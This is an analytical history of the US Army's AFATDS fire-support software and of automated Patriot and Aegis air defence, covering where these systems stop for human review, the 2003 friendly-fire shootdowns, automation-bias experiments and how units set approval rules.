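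The commander can specify the shell, fuze and number of volleys for a type of target, much as he could with TACFIRE, or he can state the percentage of damage he wants and let AFATDS calculate the ammunition from tables of weapon effects. He can also limit the number of volleys from each unit. If a target needs 18 volleys from a gun platoon and the limit is 18, a single platoon could fire them all, one after another. With a limit of six, AFATDS has to use at least three platoons, so more shells land before the enemy can take cover.

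AFATDS ranks the missions and then finds a weapon for each, instead of calculating the best plan for all the targets together. In the earlier example with two weapons and two targets, ranking would always put target A first because it is worth more, and would miss the best plan if A then got the best weapon available. Ranking makes the outcome depend on the commander's priorities instead of the order in which requests arrive, but the staff still have to foresee such a case. They could handle it with another kind of setting, which reserves particular units for particular types of target.

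### Where the software stops for a person

After these steps AFATDS recommends sending an order to a firing unit, sending a request to another headquarters, or denying the mission. The software carries out the recommendation without showing it to anyone unless it reaches an intervention point, where it stops and waits for a person. The operator at each headquarters along the route enters the conditions for that headquarters' intervention points. These can include target type, weapon, ammunition, part of the battlefield, precedence, mission value and the recommendation itself, separately or in combination.

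If the operator chooses "All", every mission that reaches that headquarters waits for someone to accept, change or reject it. A narrower rule might stop only missions that are marked "as acquired" and have a value below 50, and let the rest continue without review. Boutelle and Filak wrote that the commander could either control fire centrally by having his staff approve each mission, or let missions that met his criteria go forward automatically.

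The weights that rank the missions therefore also affect which ones a person reviews. If the launcher and the truck in the earlier example are both marked "as acquired", the sample weights give both more than 50 points, so neither waits for an operator. With the other set of weights, the launcher scores 40 and waits, while the truck scores 76 and proceeds without review. A staff officer who adjusts the weights to help the leading battalion may not realise that he has also changed which missions his colleagues review.

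In the Army's suggested arrangement for a brigade, the weapon AFATDS chooses determines where a mission stops for review. An observer's request goes first to the fire support element, the artillery staff at the headquarters of the infantry or tank battalion. That staff reviews the mission if AFATDS has chosen mortars. Otherwise the request goes to the brigade's fire support element, which reviews missions for rocket launchers, aircraft and naval guns. A cannon mission passes through both elements and stops at the artillery battalion's command post, where an operator approves it and sends the order to a firing unit. At the firing unit, the software stops only missions that it recommends denying.

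Most missions in this arrangement wait for one person's approval, and for cannon missions that person is at the artillery battalion. Brant had wanted the fire support officer beside the manoeuvre commander to make the decision instead. AFATDS allowed this but did not require it. The brigade's staff could choose to have cannon missions held for their approval too. The fire support officer could influence every cannon mission through the guidance settings without seeing any of them.

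Every headquarters in the suggested arrangement also reviews the missions that AFATDS recommends denying, and the two fire support elements review those that need clearance. Reviewing denials protects troops whose request for help the software might wrongly refuse. The arrangement has no equivalent protection against missions that the software wrongly approves. If an observer mistakes farm workers for infantry and no map restriction applies, a second person would review the mission only if a stop had been set for that type of weapon or target.

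The window that opens at a stop shows the recommended attack and the alternatives. In the 2002 version, a fire direction officer had to open the list of attack options and the technical solution before he could accept the recommendation, but this did not ensure that he considered them.

Odierno and Swingle wrote that AFATDS "is not an automated decision maker", meaning that it organised information so that the staff could advise the commander and carry out his intent. But they also described fire support officers letting high-priority missions go directly to the fire direction centre while stopping lower-priority ones for review. Under such a rule, the most important targets get the fastest response, and nobody at that headquarters considers them individually.

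Major General Leon LaPorte and Odierno reported in *Field Artillery* that on 13 occasions in a computer-simulated campaign, their division fired almost all its available artillery at a single enemy force. A brigade commander had to request this by radio, and only the division's commander or one of his deputies could approve it. The division was much less strict about ordinary targets. It "chose to err on the side of shooting questionable targets" as long as the fire had clearance, though clearance did not confirm what the target was.

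### A missile across an air corridor

*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) follows a single mission through the system. Hughes was an Army major at a centre that worked on coordination between the services. In his example, an intelligence system or a radar aircraft detects an enemy surface-to-surface missile and reports it to the corps cell that coordinates attacks deep in enemy territory. AFATDS finds the target on the high-payoff list and pairs it with one of the Army's long-range missiles.

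The path of the Army's missile crosses an air corridor, a route reserved for friendly aircraft. Army liaison officers at the air operations centre had entered the corridor into the system. The operator at the corps cell sees an amber warning, which means somebody must coordinate the mission, and presses "OK". AFATDS then sends a message to the liaison officers, whose screen shows the target with a handshake symbol. They coordinate with the air staff and approve or deny the mission. If they approve it, AFATDS sends it to the firing unit.

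Two people act in this sequence. The operator at the corps cell allows the mission to go forward for coordination, and the liaison officer decides whether the missile can safely cross the corridor. Hughes doesn't describe either of them checking that the object is an enemy missile. Whoever or whatever produced the intelligence report had already made that judgment.

Hughes wrote that in "the optimum system" the mission would need no operator intervention at the corps cell, and that the Army had planned for AFATDS to work this way. Without the operator's "OK", the liaison officer would still have to decide about the corridor. But a missile whose path crossed no corridor and broke no other restriction would produce no amber warning. If the corps cell had no other intervention points, that missile's mission could go from the intelligence system to the firing unit without anyone at the cell seeing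 it.

Boutelle and Filak wrote that, when the situation warranted it, AFATDS could match weapons to targets such as Scuds "in seconds and without human intervention". Iraq had fired Scuds from mobile launchers during the Gulf War of 1991, and a launcher could drive off soon after firing, so waiting even a few minutes for approval might mean losing the chance to hit it. This speed also makes errors harder to catch, because the system matches a weapon just as quickly to a decoy or a fuel tanker that an analyst has mistaken for a launcher.

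By 2001, Moran and Swayne were recommending something similar for enemy guns and mortars. When a radar detected a type of gun on the high-payoff list, AFATDS checked it against the map restrictions, chose the method of attack and sent the mission directly to the firing unit "without user intervention". The staff had decided clearance and priority in advance. To reduce the risk to friendly troops, the 4th Infantry Division accepted radar detections only from an area that began three kilometres beyond its coordinated fire line. Radar also made identification easier than in Hughes's example, because it traced shells in flight back to the place they were fired from, although it could not show who was nearby.

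The Army also planned to let staffs decide in advance what would set off a fire plan. In *Field Artillery*, Majors John Ellis and Daniel McCormick described "trigger events", due in the 1997 version of the software. If a brigade was worried about an attack along a valley, its staff would prepare a fire plan and enter a trigger, such as a report of enemy reconnaissance troops there. When such a report arrived from another computer system, AFATDS would start the plan automatically. By 2002, staffs could load trigger events into the guidance settings.

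A trigger goes beyond the other settings because it replaces the decision about when to attack. An officer working from the same plan on paper would read the report of reconnaissance troops and consider whether the main attack was really coming. With a trigger, the commander has to make that judgment beforehand, unless an intervention point stops the missions that follow. Ellis and McCormick also described a planned monitoring function that would let commanders follow missions as they happened and stop or change them. A commander could only do so if he was watching and acted quickly enough.

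### How much faster it was

Boutelle and Filak reported that in performance tests AFATDS processed missions in 10 to 50 percent of the time set by the Army's training standards. Boutelle was the Army's project manager and Filak worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, so both had an interest in the system's success.

They did not say what kinds of mission the tests included, how many headquarters took part, how many intervention points were on, or whether the times included waiting for clearance. These details matter because people can easily take longer than the computer. A mission that needs 20 seconds of processing and waits two minutes for an operator at each of two headquarters takes four minutes and 20 seconds. Making the software twice as fast would save only ten seconds, while removing one stop would save two minutes, so a commander in a hurry has a strong reason to remove stops.

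The comparison also used a training standard instead of TACFIRE's measured times, so it does not show how much AFATDS improved on the system it replaced. It covered only speed, not how often AFATDS chose a suitable weapon, how often operators changed its recommendation, or whether the targets matched the reports.

### What the commander has to approve himself

TACFIRE's settings had been called the Commander's Criteria, which implied that the commander had personally approved them. AFATDS had many more settings, and units learning the system had persistent trouble with them. In March 2002, the colonel who oversaw the Army's requirements for artillery software advised commanders not to leave seven of these settings to their operators. The last column of the table gives examples of what can go wrong if an operator fills in those seven without knowing what the commander wants.

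| Setting | What it controls | What a poor entry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mission prioritisation | The weights that rank missions, and the cut-off for each weapon | Use a scarce missile on a minor target, or keep the leading unit waiting |
| Target management matrix | The high-payoff targets, their precedence, the effects wanted and the excluded types | Attack something the commander wanted left alone |
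| Buffer distances | The margin used in the map check | Miss a danger to neighbouring troops, or bury the staff in clearance requests |
| Artillery restrictions | The ammunition each unit may fire, and the limits on units and volleys | Have one platoon fire for a long time when the commander wanted many guns at once |
| Attack methods | The shell, fuze and volume of fire for each type of target | Repeat an unsuitable choice every time that type of target appears |
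| Intervention points | The missions that wait for a person | Delay everything, or let through missions the commander wanted to see |
| Digital annex to the unit's standing procedures | The common settings for the whole unit | Leave different headquarters treating the same target differently |

The colonel was especially concerned about the intervention points. He wrote that the artillery could not respond quickly if every headquarters left them on "All". He wanted "management by exception", in which staffs stopped only particular kinds of mission and let the rest go through. A cautious operator who left every stop on would defeat that purpose, and so would a commander who removed the stops without first checking that the other settings reflected his intentions.

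The intelligence and fire support staffs had to agree on which AFATDS target type each piece of enemy equipment belonged to, or mistakes could arise even when each staff had done its own work properly. The 4th Infantry Division's table, for example, put minelayers, bulldozers and several other engineer vehicles under "Armor, Light". An intelligence clerk who did not know this might enter a minelayer as some other type. AFATDS would then give it a different value, and possibly a different weapon, without any sign of an error.

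Odierno and Swingle wrote in 1996 that every item entered during planning would affect the commander's intent and his fires. They thought it essential for all the division's artillery units to begin an operation with the same accurate data. AFATDS could distribute the settings electronically, which saved each headquarters from retyping them but could also spread one officer's mistake through a division.

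The colonel argued that the right settings would make AFATDS predictable. Commanders who knew what it would do with a mission would trust it with more of the routine work, and would process missions "with less human intervention". Predictability is an advantage over officers working by hand, who may treat identical requests differently when tired or busy. It also lets a staff test its rules before the fighting starts. The 4th Infantry Division ran practice missions through AFATDS during planning and used the resulting values to choose which missions would stop for a person. Such practice runs can only include the kinds of target and mistaken report that someone on the staff has thought of.

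## Air defence systems that could also fire, and tests of the people supervising them

AFATDS could carry a mission from radar report to gun battery without anyone reviewing it, but a crew still loaded and fired the guns. Two American air defence systems of the early 1980s, the Army's ground-based Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis combat system for warships, could each automatically identify a target, choose a missile and launch it.

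### Why air defence went further

The main reason was how little time there was to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 83 seconds, and the defending missile needs some of that time to reach it. In the earlier AFATDS example, a mission waited two minutes for an operator at a single headquarters, by which time this missile would already have arrived. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy centre that tests and certifies Aegis, describes the system as compressing everything from detection to engagement into seconds.

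Air defenders also have fewer kinds of object to tell apart. An artillery observer may have to distinguish infantry from farm workers, but hardly anything else in the sky follows the path of a ballistic missile. *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework* (Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues, 2002) describes the usual test, in which software projects the object's path to estimate where it will land and classifies it as a threat if that point is within a set distance of something the force is defending. Aircraft and cruise missiles are much harder to judge because they can turn, so their present course may reveal little about where they are going.

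Engineers call this first step threat evaluation, which means deciding which objects are threats and ranking them. The results feed directly into weapon assignment, the choice of which weapon engages which threat. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, explain that systems usually evaluate a threat by its capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to assess from details such as the type of aircraft and its weapons. Software has to infer intent from signs such as speed, heading, altitude and whether the aircraft has switched on its targeting radar, and these can be the same for an enemy pilot who is lost and one who is attacking.

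The ranking supplies the target values that the assignment formula needs, so when the two steps are joined, a staff officer does not have to enter them during the battle. Some systems then assign the best weapon to each threat in turn, starting with the most dangerous, while others look for the best plan against all the threats together.

Deciding how much each defended asset matters is simplest on a warship, where the system may be defending only the ship. Roux and van Vuuren write that navies often run such systems fully automatically, mainly against missiles launched from a distance. A ground battery may have to defend a port, an airfield and a headquarters several kilometres apart, and someone has to decide beforehand which matters most.

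Shafer and colleagues explain that planners turn rules and procedures like these into settings for each unit's weapons, and the settings then determine both threat evaluation and weapon assignment during the battle. These settings resemble the guidance settings in AFATDS, with the large difference that they also help determine what the target is. AFATDS applied its settings to reports in which an observer, analyst or radar had already identified the target.

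### From approval to veto

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, while an assistant helps to follow the tracks and fires the missile.

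John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, gives a history of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot crews worked much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also used. When the Army first issued Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

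From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to take part in each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on it, but the Army did not act on the warning.

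Patriot operators also had few ways to influence an automatic engagement other than halting it, whereas AFATDS staff could stop some kinds of mission for review and let others through.

Aegis crews have more choice. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, says in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that the system could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start. How much a crew automates depends on how much they trust it. The software pairs weapons with targets and chooses, for example, whether to use a long-range missile early or wait. Under "command by negation", the operator watches these choices and cancels any that look wrong. In Watermolen's description, the operator selects the weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception. Both descriptions can be accurate,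 since crews can choose different settings for different threats.

Calabrese says newer versions show operators the reasons for a choice and the probabilities behind it. He also says there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop" against the fastest threats. His company sells the automation, but an 83-second flight time supports his claim. The short flight time also limits how much the explanations can help, because operators need time to read them.

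### Two aircraft and three deaths

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged their missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft.

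The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar screen that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men in the aircraft, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

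Several things had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not query the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio and had a poor picture of the traffic around them.

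The computer used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying objects as hostile, so the missing reply gave the crew no independent reason to believe the symbol, though it must have looked like confirmation. Waiting would have helped more, since the inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may lose its radar and be killed, and this crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

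*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. If so, a person gave the required approval, and that step did not prevent the mistake.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby. Hawley writes that the batteries could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which apparently gave commanders the second look they wanted. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired. The shootdown killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who, Fox News reported, was on a bombing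 run in an F/A-18 near Karbala.

Accounts differ on how White's aircraft became the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to Hawley's later account, the Patriot missile flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. CNAS considers this possible but says the reason remains unknown. In both accounts, the people involved wrongly believed that a missile was incoming.

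The standby order had in effect created an intervention point, but it protected aircraft only if the director remembered which mode the batteries were in. The AFATDS weights could cause a similar surprise, since changing them to help one battalion also changed which missions a person reviewed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging unfairly with hindsight, and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

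### Why the crews believed the screen

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but that training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

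The Defense Science Board thought that such training and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

A hypothetical error rate shows why the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles matters. Suppose the software never misses a real missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 sorties with nine enemy missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy fired 400 missiles instead, the same software would still raise about four false alarms, but only 1 percent of its alarms would be false. A crew could reasonably trust an alarm much more in the second case.

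*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the system's long-run error rate reliably, but the Army considered 18 percent unacceptable.

The general commanding the Army's air defence centre had asked Hawley's team how such incidents had become almost inevitable. The team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. They concluded that the operators had shown automation bias, relying on the machine more than its reliability justified. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but engineers did not fully correct the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Units practised set routines and often put inexperienced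 people in the most important posts. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too deadly to give to crews with so little training.

Hawley put most of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders. Over many years, their decisions had left the operators with whatever tasks the computer could not do, and nobody had properly checked whether people could do them.

Both Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and better training. This would work only if well-trained people could supervise such a system reliably, which Hawley doubted by 2017. He described operators who had little to do for hours and then had to understand an unfamiliar situation within a minute. The general had described this to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More training might help operators in that minute, but it does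 little to keep them alert during the hours before it.

Hawley was equally sceptical of the official requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined it, and officials were often satisfied if someone was sitting at the console. He argued that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if it nominally has a human supervisor.

The Army added more oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was hardly any longer, that crew members still moved on before becoming proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

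After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the simpler step of barring the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile might well have arrived before approval came. The Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and fortunately faced no more ballistic missiles.

### Stopping a mistake after it starts

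CNAS makes a more favourable case for human supervisors. The crews failed to prevent the two shootdowns, but people then changed how the batteries operated and stopped the errors from spreading. A fault in fully autonomous software could make every battery repeat the same mistake until its missiles ran out. CNAS argues that people vary more, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same error at once.

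Central Command's account of the F/A-18 weakens the second part of this argument. If it is right, operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake about the same aircraft. People with the same training, looking at information from the same kind of system, may vary much less than people in general.

In a more recent case involving Aegis, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a failure by people aboard the cruiser to speak up forcefully enough. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", word spread that the ship might have fired at a friendly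 aircraft, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes.

These findings concern people and organisation, and do not establish that the software caused the mistake. They are relevant to command by negation, which depends on someone cancelling a wrong engagement in time. Five minutes is several times longer than the missile's flight in the earlier example.

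### Experiments on approving a machine's advice

The shootdowns cannot show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody counted the times crews rightly overruled the computer. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving many people the same task and varying the advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers gave some of them advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

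This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make operators trust a system more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, rather than training anyone. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, without a crew or an incoming missile. Their task was closer to the Patriot crew's than to that of a fire direction officer, who usually receives a description of a target from someone else and may be able to question that person before firing.

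Even with more time for each target, operators may not have enough. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, performance fell significantly on three measures, as did the operators' awareness of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

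The researchers were measuring workload, not willingness to accept wrong advice, but their result may matter more to artillery than the one minute the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. If ten fire missions reach an officer together and all must go out within five minutes, he has 30 seconds for each, half the time the Patriot crew had. Setting every AFATDS intervention point to "All" could cause this kind of overload in heavy fighting. An officer with a long queue might then approve missions almost automatically, although the records would show that a person had reviewed each one.

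By contrast, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, reported that the people with the most to gain from targeting aids often rejected them. *Decision Support System Engineering for Time Critical Targeting*, by Pedersen, Van Zandt and colleagues, describes software for attacking mobile missile launchers and similar targets. These might stay exposed for up to about an hour and a half, which is much closer to artillery's timescale than to Patriot's. The researchers had helped to develop such aids, and the military had tried some of them in exercises. Users who did not believe an aid worked properly were likely to ignore it or to dismiss any result that seemed counterintuitive.

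Some of this distrust was reasonable. The Air Force's Attack Operations Decision Aid calculated the best pairing of several weapons with several targets. It needed the probability that each weapon would destroy each target, but the database often listed an aircraft's weapon only as "best available", which has no such probability. It also needed commanders to put numbers on the value of targets and of their own aircraft, which they did not normally do. A commander who disagreed with the program's answer might have found a real error, or he might have been rejecting a better plan than his own. As the earlier example with two weapons showed, the best plan can send the better weapon to the less valuable target, which many officers would take for a mistake.

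Pedersen and colleagues reported their experience as developers. They did not run a controlled trial or count how many of the rejected recommendations were sound. They describe AFATDS as a similar aid but do not report that it went through the exercises. Means, Darling and Perron (2004), in *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to Time Critical Targeting Functionality*, studied what users needed from a later Air Force system that would also recommend pairings. They interviewed experts, broke the work into goals, and asked users to rate how important each piece of information was and how easy it should be to find. The developer used the results to improve the displays. A better display may help an operator notice a bad pairing, but the ratings could not establish whether it did, because nobody gave the users deliberately wrong recommendations.

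## What American units did with AFATDS, 2001 to 2026

In October 2001, the 4th Infantry Division fought a simulated campaign on Balkan terrain against an opponent who hid guns and rocket launchers in towns, one or two at a time. The opponent expected the Americans either to hold their fire or to kill civilians and lose public support. In *4th ID DCX II* (2002), Colonel Charles Allen, who commanded the division's artillery, explained how the division used AFATDS to refer these targets to a senior officer.

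### More than 400 areas on the map

The division's staff drew more than 400 no-fire and restrictive fire areas around towns and protected sites. When a mission's target fell inside one, AFATDS stopped the mission and flagged it for coordination. A commander then decided whether to attack. The corps commander had delegated this authority to his division commanders, and the 4th Infantry Division's commander passed it on to his assistant commanders, to Allen, and to the commanders of the infantry and tank brigades.

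A military lawyer and a civil affairs officer, whose job was to know about the local population, advised whichever commander was handling the case. They considered what the enemy weapon was, what it was doing to friendly troops, and what harm an attack might do to civilians. The lawyer recorded the circumstances and the decision, whether or not the commander chose to fire. Public affairs staff received the record so they could address possible civilian harm before anyone else raised it.

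These stops depended on a target's location, so they applied to even the most valuable targets. A mission with a value of 100 against a rocket launcher might have passed every intervention point set by value, but it still had to wait if the launcher was in a town.

Some officers objected that there were too many areas and that the stops made the artillery unacceptably slow. They argued that American soldiers always have the right to defend themselves. Allen wrote that the division had taken the same view earlier in its training. He replied that even fire in self-defence must be proportionate, and that commanders must decide deliberately.

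He accepted that some of the stops were needless. Several times the civil affairs officer told the commander that a town was empty, or that only enemy troops were left in it. Regular updates to the map would have prevented some of these stops. An outdated map can also fail to stop a mission that endangers civilians, if the townspeople have moved to a wood that nobody has marked. A staff will notice needless stops because they delay missions, but AFATDS gives no warning about civilians who aren't on the map.

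Allen did not report how many missions waited, or for how long. Elsewhere in the exercise, he wrote, the division took so long to approve its own long-range missiles that it had "little or no success" against the enemy's Smerch rocket launchers, which could fire 70 kilometres and then drive away. It did better by redirecting aircraft already in the air.

### How the rules set the time for each decision

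In an invented example, three commanders share the approvals and spend four minutes on each case, so together they can decide 45 cases an hour. If the map areas stop 50 missions an hour, the queue grows by five every hour. The table assumes that cases arrive evenly.

| Missions stopped per hour | Cases waiting after two hours | Wait before anyone considers a new case | Time available per case if the commanders keep up |
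|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | None | 4.5 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | None | 4 minutes |
| 50 | 10 | 13 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 60 | 30 | 40 minutes | 3 minutes |

A mobile launcher may well have left within 13 minutes. The commanders can avoid the queue by deciding faster, but that leaves less time to ask whether the town is empty. The staff can instead reduce the number of stops. If ten of the 50 stops come from outdated areas, removing those areas gives the commanders 4.5 minutes for each remaining case instead of 3.6. The time saved would be the same if those areas still had people in them.

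The officer who draws the areas therefore helps decide how long a commander can think about each target. This is harder to plan in battle because requests come in bursts, so a queue can form even when they average well below 45 an hour.

### Firing back in Iraq

When the 3rd Infantry Division invaded Iraq in 2003, it did not use the automatic route from radar to firing unit that Moran and Swayne had recommended. Brian Borer and Noel Nicolle, two of the officers who ran its counterfire (fire against enemy artillery), described their methods in *Field Artillery* (2003).

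The coalition wanted Iraqis to see its troops as liberators, and intelligence reports warned that Iraqi gunners would probably set up in schoolyards and near mosques. The division's artillery headquarters therefore "cleared and validated every acquisition", meaning every radar detection. To save time, it did the computer work and the human checks at the same time.

While AFATDS operators checked the map restrictions and the range, other officers checked whether the detection was real and whether the shells were landing near friendly troops. They looked at the firing point on satellite images and compared it with a list of 17,000 places that the coalition had told its forces not to strike. These checks normally took less than two minutes. They then asked the brigade responsible for that ground to clear the mission, and the division's forward command post to clear the airspace.

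Meanwhile, the operators had sent the mission, marked "at my command", to the rocket battalion, so the crew could prepare but not fire. The mission was normally on the launcher by the time the clearances came through. A colonel or lieutenant colonel then gave the order to fire. On average, the rockets left six minutes and 37 seconds after the radar detection.

The human checks added less delay when officers did them while the computer and the crew worked. If the computer and the crew need three minutes and the officers need six, the work takes six minutes instead of nine. AFATDS routed the mission in this arrangement, and an officer decided whether to fire.

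A military lawyer in the division's command post learned how the radar worked and helped write rules of engagement that artillery officers could apply directly. Unlike commanders in the 2001 exercise, they did not have to wait for a legal opinion on each target.

Judging whether a detection was real took experience. Small-arms fire, vehicles and helicopter blades could produce false detections. The division had learned to recognise the patterns from more than 6,000 detections in Kosovo. A helicopter produced evenly spaced parallel lines, while anti-aircraft fire looked like a starburst. Officers waited for a second detection before attacking.

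They also left several automatic features unused. The radar could turn a detection inside a marked zone into an urgent call for fire, but that message omitted where the enemy shells would land, which the officers needed for their checks. The radar could also screen out repeated detections from one place, but Borer and Nicolle thought using this filter might have hidden a second attack from a position the division had already hit.

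In one case, the clearance procedure prevented the division from attacking its own troops. An American artillery battalion had stopped to fire an emergency mission while out of contact with headquarters, and the radar reported its howitzers as hostile. Staff could mask friendly guns by marking zones for the radar to ignore, but none covered this position. The 4th Infantry Division's earlier rule, which accepted detections only from well beyond its coordinated fire line, might also have excluded the battalion, depending on where it had stopped.

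In 21 days, the headquarters processed more than 1,800 detections and fired 74 counterfire missions itself. It passed some other targets to the brigades' guns or to aircraft. Borer and Nicolle reported that Iraqi artillery and mortars killed none of the division's soldiers, and that they knew of no friendly-fire deaths or violations of the law of war from counterfire. They were describing their own work, and had no second division using automatic routing to compare it with. Their workload averaged fewer than four detections an hour, much lighter than in the queue example. When many detections arrived at once, they started with the most central enemy gun.

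The Army was prepared to fire on a radar detection after these checks, but the Air Force did not accept one as positive identification, so its pilots had to find the target themselves. This took time, especially at night or in bad weather. Borer and Nicolle wanted the Air Force to change its rule.

### Clearing the air in advance

After the invasion, insurgents fired mortars at American bases, then abandoned the weapons or quickly moved them. The 4th Infantry Division wanted to respond quickly, but aircraft from several countries and services crossed its area, and many of their crews could not talk to the troops below.

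Pinnell, Hamilton and Oeschger (2004), in *Deconflicting Army Aircraft and Indirect Fires*, described one way to keep shells and aircraft apart. For a light howitzer battery firing at a range of seven kilometres, a brigade could close the airspace within 500 metres of the guns, up to a height of 300 feet. The shells would be above 300 feet when they left that area, so helicopters could fly below them until the shells came down near the target.

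The 4th Infantry Division closed much larger circles of airspace. Michael Donahue and Carl Robinson, of its fire support staff, explained in the same issue of *Field Artillery* that each circle's radius matched the distance the unit was likely to fire. AFATDS could draw the circle but had no symbol for closed airspace, so the staff had to translate it into the form pilots used and add it to the daily airspace order. Guns inside the circle could then respond in any direction without checking for passing aircraft each time. A pilot who needed to enter could contact the staff that had set up the area.

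This replaced most of the decision about aircraft with a rule, but it did not help establish whether a mortar had fired from a family's yard. It also relied on every pilot having the current order. Donahue and Robinson wrote that one brigade had faced a mortar attack every night, and that the attacks stopped within a week after it began firing nightly to disrupt the insurgents. They did not say how much time the closed airspace saved, or whether anything else had changed that week.

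The software improved during these wars. AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark* reports that users sent in 107 comments based on operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the developers had dealt with 15 of them in software issued to forces in Iraq before July 2003. Later updates added live positions from friendly units' tracking devices, which allowed faster safety checks and began to fill the gap in the 2002 version. A manager at Raytheon, the manufacturer, called AFATDS "a rules-based expert system" that made recommendations. The article gives no clearance times for either country, so it cannot show whether troops in Afghanistan waited longer than the 3rd Infantry Division had.

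### Back to voice radio

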